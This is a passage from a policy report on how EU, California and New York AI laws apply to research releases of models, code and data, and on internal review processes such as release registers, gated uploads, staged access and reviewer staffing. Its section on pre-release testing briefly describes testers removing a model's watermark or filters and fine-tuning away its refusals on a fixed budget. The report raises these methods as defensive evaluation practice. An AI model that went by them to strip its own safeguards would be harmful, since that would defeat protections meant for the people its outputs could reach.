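How the ban applies to open weights depends largely on what counts as a significant modification. Deleting a filter from a short script probably doesn't count, but retraining the model on thousands of images might. The ban therefore gives reviewers another reason to test a model without its filters. Microsoft left content moderation to users when it released its Mage-Flow image models. There is no public evidence that those models can produce banned material, but a team releasing similar models in Europe now would have to check whether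 theirs can.

The provider must also correct misuse after release, and the recital allows for how the provider distributed the system, "such as open-source releases". This concession is sensible, but it leaves a provider of open weights with little to do after the upload, so compliance depends mostly on the safeguards built in beforehand.

### California's and New York's frontier laws

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Microsoft, Google and Meta each earn far more than that, so whether those duties apply to them depends only on how much compute they used to train a model.

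A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test, but a developer that promises one in its framework must carry it out or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature.

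SB 53 has no exemption for corporate research. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes open weights. Sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A research group could also come under the law with very little training of its own. The computation used to define a frontier model includes the original training run, so a light fine-tune of the company's own frontier model would still be a frontier model.

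The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harms that research releases have caused so far. To qualify, a single incident must contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Cloning a manager's voice to steal $200,000 is a serious fraud, but the loss is far below the damage threshold.

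According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of California's law would have required independent audits from 2030, but a later revision dropped the audits and excluded foundation models below the computation threshold. The final text says that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds for models and revenue. Developers must describe their frameworks "in detail" and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

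The RAISE Act exempts academic research, but only at accredited colleges and universities in New York and a public research consortium. A company laboratory that writes a paper with one of those universities still has to comply. Large developers must also file a statement with the state before they deploy a frontier model, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, so filing it doesn't mean the state has approved the model.

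Both laws make a company's frontier framework partly enforceable, which is an improvement on a voluntary promise, but they don't cover its general rules. A laboratory that skipped a toxicity test for a small model, as the WizardLM team did, could break company policy without violating either law. The penalties might also discourage companies from promising more than they have to. Microsoft narrowed its framework in February 2026 to align it with regulations, although nothing public suggests that it did so because of the penalties.

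### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 applies to far more research releases because it has no minimum model size. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI for public use in California have had to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and the types of content, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification under the law, according to Securiti's *Assembly Bill 2013*, so a team that adapts another company's model may have to publish its own summary. Microsoft has published one for its Phi-4-Reasoning model.

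The law's main limitation is that it requires developers to publish only a "high-level" summary and doesn't define "high-level". Conventus Law points out that the law also has no compliance mechanism of its own. A laboratory could fully comply by describing the recordings it used to train a voice model, without checking how well the model imitates people.

The summary could still help internal reviewers. If a company's lawyers have to see it before publication, they learn that a release is coming and can tell the safety team, though the law doesn't require them to.

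| Law | Research releases it can reach | Duty to test | Duty to disclose | Duty to follow own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: ordinary general-purpose models | Broadly capable models above about 10²³ operations | No | Training-data summary; other documentation unless the model is open source | Copyright policy only |
| EU: models with systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Yes | Documentation and serious incidents | Copyright policy only |
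| EU: high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Systems with listed uses | Yes | Technical documentation | A quality-management system |
| EU: marking of synthetic content | Systems that generate audio, images, video or text | No | Machine-readable marks on outputs | No |
| EU: ban on sexual material | Systems that could foreseeably produce it | In practice, for this harm | No | No |
| California: SB 53 | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | As far as the company's framework promises it | Framework, release report and incidents | Yes |
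| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same | The same, plus ownership details | Yes |
| California: AB 2013 | Generative systems of any size for public use | No | Training-data summary | No |

### Which releases does nobody have to test?

None of these laws requires a safety test for a paper, a dataset or code released without a model. Privacy law may restrict a dataset of people's faces, but privacy is a separate issue from what others could build with the dataset.

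The law also does not require safety review of most small language models and agents. The duties that apply to them mostly concern training data and copyright, so a laboratory could train a successor to Fara-7B, publish the weights and provide every required document without testing whether the agent would open 100 fake accounts.

In Europe, the provider of a voice model may have to mark the model's output. Because the ban on sexual material includes audio, the provider may also have to check whether the model can produce explicit recordings in a real person's voice. It doesn't have to check whether the model can fool someone's bank or family, although that is the more obvious danger.

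Specialized scientific models may be the most serious omission. The hypothetical protein-design model that would fall outside Meta's framework would also fall outside these laws, so none of them would require its makers to test it before posting the weights. It isn't general-purpose under the EU's guidelines because it doesn't generate text or images. It isn't a foundation model under the California and New York laws, however much computation went into it, because it isn't designed for general use.

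## What would close the gaps, and at what cost?

A company could close most of the gaps with fairly ordinary tools: rules that explicitly cover research releases, a list of planned releases and accounts, tests that assume people will remove the safeguards, and accounts that stay locked until a reviewer approves. Google already uses several of these for open-source code. The extra staff cost would be small if most releases got only a quick check. It is harder to avoid long waits before conference deadlines and to keep reviews from becoming a formality.

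### Rules that name research releases

A company's rules could list papers, code, datasets, demos and model weights instead of "products" or "launches", and state which review each needs. The rules should apply to everything employees and interns make at work, whichever account they publish it from.

Google's open-source rules come close to this. *Releasing Code* covers any Google-owned source code that leaves the company, including code from interns and side projects. Papers go through a separate process, but code released with a paper still needs open-source approval. According to Google's *Getting Approval*, reviewers also check any launch that includes machine-learning code, pre-trained models or datasets against the company's AI Principles.

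This partly answers an earlier question about Google Research, whose models may or may not go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. If Google Research publishes a model with its code, the open-source rules apply. Whether they cover weights posted alone is less clear, because the rules define a release in terms of source code. Google describes these rules as a public copy of its internal documentation, but parts date from 2020 and 2021, so the current version may differ.

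The exceptions are easier to exploit than the main rule. Google has a much lighter process for snippets of fewer than 100 lines, which avoids a lot of unnecessary paperwork. But length is a poor guide to risk, since a script that strips the watermark from a voice model's output could be that short. In 2020, Google also let an intern's supervisor approve a release in place of a manager, as long as the project released no existing Google code. An intern who trained a voice model from scratch could have met that condition, although the AI Principles review would still have applied.

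A company and a university need to sign an agreement before joint work starts, because the company can't impose its rules on a co-author who already has the files. The agreement could let both partners publish their findings freely but require both to consent before anyone posts weights. Some academics would refuse to sign. When someone outside Google needs to own the copyright, the company uses a different process that its open-source team doesn't run. Unless that process has its own AI review, a university-owned model could be released without one.

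Naming research in the rules would also correct a common belief among researchers. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2024) reports interviews with 25 researchers from 12 technology companies. Many thought their work affected society only when a product used it, and several thought the product teams should be responsible for any harm. One, who worked on graphics software, saw no need to consider harm because the results were tools for other researchers. If everyone left responsibility to product teams, nobody would be responsible for model weights that strangers download but no product uses. The interviewers found participants partly through their own contacts, so the sample may not be typical.

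### A register of releases and accounts

A register would give reviewers notice of a release while the team is still working on it. Each entry would name the files, the person responsible, the expected date and the account the files will go to. The company would also list every account its research groups publish from and everyone who can upload to each one.

Google requires an entry in an internal tracking system for every open-source launch. Teams usually put the code in an internal repository, where reviewers can examine it before publication. According to Google's *GitHub Organizations*, employees must not create new GitHub organizations (shared accounts) for Google projects on their own. When Google buys a company that already has one, the acquired company adds a central Google administrator as an owner.

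The people who run an account also need successors. Google's *Requesting a New GitHub Org* requires a plan for replacing them if they leave, and Google may close an account that nobody maintains. A company could make a similar check whenever it reorganizes. Before a laboratory moves between divisions, both divisions would go through its accounts and unfinished releases and agree on a reviewer for each.

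Registers fail when people forget to use them or register too late. Sixteen of the 25 researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed said they started thinking about a paper's social impact statement only when the deadline was close. It would therefore be safer to create the entry when a team asks for something it needs. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues tied a review at Stanford University to research grants, and in *ESR* (2021) they suggest that companies could tie one to approval for new staff or interns. A request for enough computing time to train a speech model could also open an entry automatically, though this would miss datasets and light fine-tuning.

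A register also has to handle changes to already approved projects. Under Google's rules, an update to an approved repository doesn't need a new open-source launch. A team can also apply before writing any code by describing its plans. Both rules make sense for ordinary software, because otherwise every bug fix would need approval. But a team might be able to get approval for a nearly empty repository and add a model to it a year later. Google warns that some updates need a launch review in the employee's own division, which might catch the added model. A clearer rule would require a new entry for any new weights or dataset, even if the code hardly changed.

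A register would not show an upload from a university co-author's personal account. The company could search GitHub and Hugging Face every week for files linked to its researchers' recent papers. The search would find an unregistered model too late to prevent its release, but the company would learn how often its register missed one.

### Testing a release without its safeguards

Testers should start with exactly what a stranger could download, so they would test the hypothetical voice model without its watermark step. For a language model, they would also try to train away its refusals on a fixed budget, such as two days' work and $500 of computing time. The budget matters because a tester with unlimited time and money can make almost any model misbehave.

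Reviewers also need to know how much the release adds to what people can already do. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) advises researchers to focus on the extra capability their own work provides. It also recommends reporting how much computation a project used, which indicates how easily others could build a similar model. Withholding the weights would achieve little if they could do so for $2,000.

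This comparison can mislead if everyone uses it. Ten laboratories could each release a voice model slightly better than the last and correctly argue that it added little, but together the models would make fraud much easier. Partnership on AI acknowledges that even a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point.

Researchers often need help to think of possible misuses. All but two of Deng and colleagues' interviewees confused harm to society with research integrity or the protection of study participants. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an earlier British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their work when they applied for a grant. It reports that very few considered environmental effects and none addressed future effects on society.

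Better questions can help researchers notice risks. Two of the researchers in Deng's study initially saw little need to assess their work and mentioned only one harm, deliberate misuse. As they went through a draft assessment form, both thought of ways people could misuse their research by accident.

Some researchers notice a danger but don't mention it. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software worried about misuse, especially by people under 18, but kept quiet because a manager was excited about the project. Reviewers could separately ask each team member, including interns, what worries them most about a release. That would take a few minutes per person, and the manager wouldn't need to know who had raised a concern.

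### What Stanford's review changed

Since 2020, researchers who want certain Stanford AI grants have had to complete the university's Ethics and Society Review before they receive the money, so that the review can influence the research before it begins. They write a statement of a page or more about the risks to society and how their design will reduce them. The funding program first selects proposals on merit. At least two academics, including one from outside the proposal's field, then read each selected proposal, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. The panel approves some proposals with comments and asks other applicants to respond before approving theirs.

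In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the small projects, panelists raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

In a survey about the small projects, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their research design. That is encouraging for a process that takes about a page of writing, but it is weak evidence that the research became safer, because a third of the lead researchers didn't answer and there was no comparison group. Only four of the 16 people interviewed could name a specific change, although one team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy.

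Some of the commitments were also modest. One team planned a sensor that detects stress at work, and an oppressive employer could use it to monitor staff. After discussions with the panel, the researchers promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in all their papers. An employer who copied the design could still leave those protections out.

Stanford's institute for human-centered AI reported that, by November 2024, the program had reviewed more than 160 proposals and reviewers had identified a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of projects (Stanford HAI, 2024). In one case, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. After reading an example in the review form, they realized that the algorithm could also help someone design a poison. The panel asked for stronger safeguards, so the team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists,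 and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. The program then began writing its own framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Starting review early probably helps, since reviewers seem to have less influence once the work is finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) identified 2,498 conference submissions that peer reviewers had flagged for ethics review. It then looked at projects that authors had resubmitted after a rejection or withdrawal. Only 76 of these resubmissions, or 17%, had notable changes to the research, such as a new safety evaluation or different rules for access to the data. The comparison with Stanford is loose, because the Stanford figure comes from researchers' own accounts and the conference authors could try another conference. But one Stanford researcher also couldn't act on the panel's comments, because they concerned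 data collection that was already complete.

A company would need both early review and a test before release, because a proposal doesn't show how convincingly the finished model will imitate someone. Microsoft Research already had a possible starting point in its ethics review program, which was established in 2013 and inspired Stanford's. The program considers effects on communities and societies as well as on study participants, but it isn't clear whether it examines finished models.

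### Access in stages and a plan for misuse

If a test leaves reviewers unsure, the company can widen access gradually. Partnership on AI suggests releasing work in stages, removing dangerous details from a paper, or giving the code only to vetted people. Each stage needs a written condition for moving to the next; otherwise it only delays the release. For example, the voice team might run a demo for three months and release the weights only if a new test shows that they add little to what fraudsters can already download. Finding no misuse of the demo wouldn't be enough, because fraudsters have good reason to avoid a service that records requests.

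Vetted access works best with few recipients. At the 0.5% risk per person assumed earlier for LLaMA, sharing the weights with only 20 people would reduce the chance of a leak to about 10%. But when choosing a small group, the company could favor researchers who are unlikely to criticize it.

The team also needs a plan for misuse that happens anyway. The plan should name someone who can take the page down on a weekend, specify what evidence would justify doing so, and list contacts at the sites most likely to host copies. Microsoft formalized incident-response playbooks on 13 topics in 2025, and its Security Response Center processed more than 11,000 submissions. A research group could use the same system instead of building its own.

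VibeVoice showed that when weights are open, most of the useful preparation has to happen before release. The team could publish a detector for the model's output. Bernstein and colleagues report that Stanford's panel approved of a similar idea, a "paired forensic model", for a remote-sensing project. But a fraudster can use the detector to find out which recordings escape it.

A company should also check later whether its reviewers were right. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that approval before a project begins doesn't cover everything that matters ethically. Six months after a risky release, reviewers could compare the misuse they expected with the misuse people reported, though they would miss unreported cases.

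### A gate on company accounts

A release gate stops researchers from publishing directly from the company's accounts. They submit their files, a reviewer approves them, and software uploads exactly those files. To prevent a swap, the software can store a digital fingerprint of the approved files and reject anything that doesn't match. A team then couldn't use its approval for a demo to upload model weights later. Such a gate could have kept WizardLM-2 private until someone recorded the missing test.

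Google has built part of such a system for GitHub. A team receives a new public repository only after its launch is approved, according to Google's *GitHub repositories*. The team then gets administrator rights and can upload its code, so the approval controls the creation of the repository but not every file added later. People outside the company shouldn't receive administrator rights, according to Google's *GitHub Organization Owners*. Employees may publish side projects from personal accounts, where Google has a rule but no technical control to enforce it. A laboratory that uses Hugging Face would need a separate control there.

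Who approves a release also matters. At Google, one of the approvers is the requester's manager, because the open-source office often doesn't know enough about the project. But a research manager may want the paper published as much as the authors do. The guidance encourages managers to approve a release unless there is a good reason not to, such as business secrets, unwanted competition with other Google projects, or failure to meet a team's own standards for things like documentation.

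Google's *Preparing For Release* says that the open-source office focuses mainly on licensing and legal issues and can't catch every problem. That leaves the AI Principles review as the main check on whether a model is dangerous, but the guidance gives no details of that review. Google's approval process could be very effective at stopping unapproved releases and still allow a harmful one that everyone approved.

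High-risk releases should need a second approver from outside the research group, whose pay and promotion don't depend on the group's publications. The second approver could start approving releases without examining them, so the company should count how often they refuse or change one. If they approve 200 in a row without changes, either the teams are extremely careful or the approver isn't looking closely. The company should also record every use of an emergency override and report it to someone outside the research group.

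Reviewers can approve part of a project and reject the rest. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a law enforcement agency that wanted to use face recognition at traffic stops, at prison check-in and to check prisoners moving around inside. Microsoft's reviewers rejected the use at traffic stops but supported a trial in the prison, with human control and staff training. Reviewers of a voice model could similarly approve the paper and a fixed set of voices but withhold the component that copies new ones. Microsoft's reviewers learned of the agency's request because an employee reported it, so even reviewers with the power to block a use may depend on someone noticing the problem.

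Reviewers need a way to appeal as much as researchers do, preferably to a panel outside both the research group and the review office. Otherwise an executive could overrule a reviewer's refusal in private. The panel's written reasons could also help later teams predict what reviewers will accept. Microsoft's responsible-AI champions already look at past cases for guidance. The panel would still be weak if its members mainly wanted fast releases.

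### How many reviewers would a company need?

The number depends mostly on how many releases get a thorough review. Consider an invented company whose research groups make 400 releases a year:

| Level of review | Releases | Hours for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 300 | 0.5 | 150 |
| Medium | 80 | 8 | 640 |
| Thorough | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Total | 400 | | 2,390 |

If each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, this takes about 1.5 reviewers. Giving every release 80 hours would take 20 reviewers. Moving another 20 releases from medium to thorough review would add 1,440 hours, or nearly one more reviewer. The example leaves out computing costs and the researchers' own time.

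The company could choose the level of review by checking for features that make research riskier. Partnership on AI suggests asking, among other things, whether the work lets someone impersonate people, makes an activity vastly easier to do at scale, or involves a vulnerable community. The voice model would get a thorough review because of the impersonation risk alone.

Mistakes in this sorting could be serious. If reviewers or researchers wrongly put 5% of the high-risk releases in the light group, that would be one release a year. A random check of 10% of the light group would have a one-in-ten chance of including it, so on average the company would make this mistake ten times before a check included one of these releases.

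A second look at every light case would work better than a random check. Having someone other than the first reviewer spend ten minutes reading each description would take about 50 hours a year. That person would probably notice a voice model put in the wrong group, but not one that its makers had described as a compression tool.

The EU's Horizon 2020 research program used a similar system. Applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and independent experts examined the proposals that needed more attention. For European Research Council grants, staff generally also checked proposals that raised no immediate concerns, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. These applicants therefore couldn't automatically avoid further review by ticking "no" in every box.

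### Delay, box-ticking and researchers who leave

A company with enough reviewers for the year's work can still have long waits, because researchers often finish their work at the same time. Suppose a quarter of the invented company's releases, with the usual mix of risks, arrive in the two weeks before a major conference. They need about 600 hours of review, which would take 1.5 reviewers more than 12 weeks. Five thorough reviews account for 400 of those hours, so starting them months earlier would cut the remaining work to about four weeks. The company could shorten that further by borrowing reviewers from other departments, or it could let papers go ahead while the code and weights waited.

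Existing open-source reviews are faster than that. Google says its process typically takes less than a week, and employees can ask for help if any step takes more than three working days. Yahoo's open-source office reviews projects on Monday mornings, and a project submitted after 9 a.m. waits until the following Monday, according to Yahoo's *Publishing your Project*. A team that submits an hour late could miss a Friday deadline, but the schedule is predictable. Testing a model for misuse would take longer than most of these checks.

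In most cases the company could publish the paper on time and hold back only the files that need testing. That doesn't help if the weights are the main contribution, or if the conference expects them with the paper. The team would then have to start its review earlier or risk missing the conference.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. One researcher told Deng and colleagues that industry researchers treat conferences' impact requirements as mere checklists. They could treat a company's form the same way, and Partnership on AI warns that a superficial process can create a false sense of security. It also notes that researchers may hide serious risks if admitting them makes refusal more likely.

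A company can reduce box-ticking by asking for results instead of assurances. For example, a form could ask how many of ten colleagues a voice model fooled. That is much harder to answer carelessly than whether the model "could be misused for impersonation", which a team can answer without trying it. Reviewers should also look for risks themselves, so that a team gains little by leaving one out. Managers can praise researchers who report problems early. Stanford changed its form after applicants named possible harms and then argued that they were unlikely. Applicants now have to explain what they will do about each risk.

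Reviewers also need to drop questions that don't apply to a project. Stanford's panel asked one researcher about sharing sea-level findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The researcher explained that living near an ice sheet didn't mean a community's sea level would change more, and the panel accepted this. The researcher said having to invent an answer anyway would have felt like "servicing a bureaucratic process".

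Some researchers may leave if they can no longer publish as they like. Some reportedly left Google DeepMind over its publication rules, though those rules also held back findings for commercial reasons. A safety review that mainly affected downloadable files would probably cause fewer departures.

Stanford's experience is more encouraging. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those the panel hadn't asked for a response would do so only if required. Everyone who had gone through further discussion would do it voluntarily. But these were academics seeking grants, and a few had applied partly because of the review. Researchers at technology companies, by contrast, can often find a job at a rival with fewer restrictions.

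In the invented company, only 20 of the 400 releases a year would get a thorough review. Most researchers would rarely have to do more than fill out a short form, provided reviewers answered on time. Those who build voice models or browser agents would face much more scrutiny, and the company might lose some of them even if its reviewers were quick and fair.
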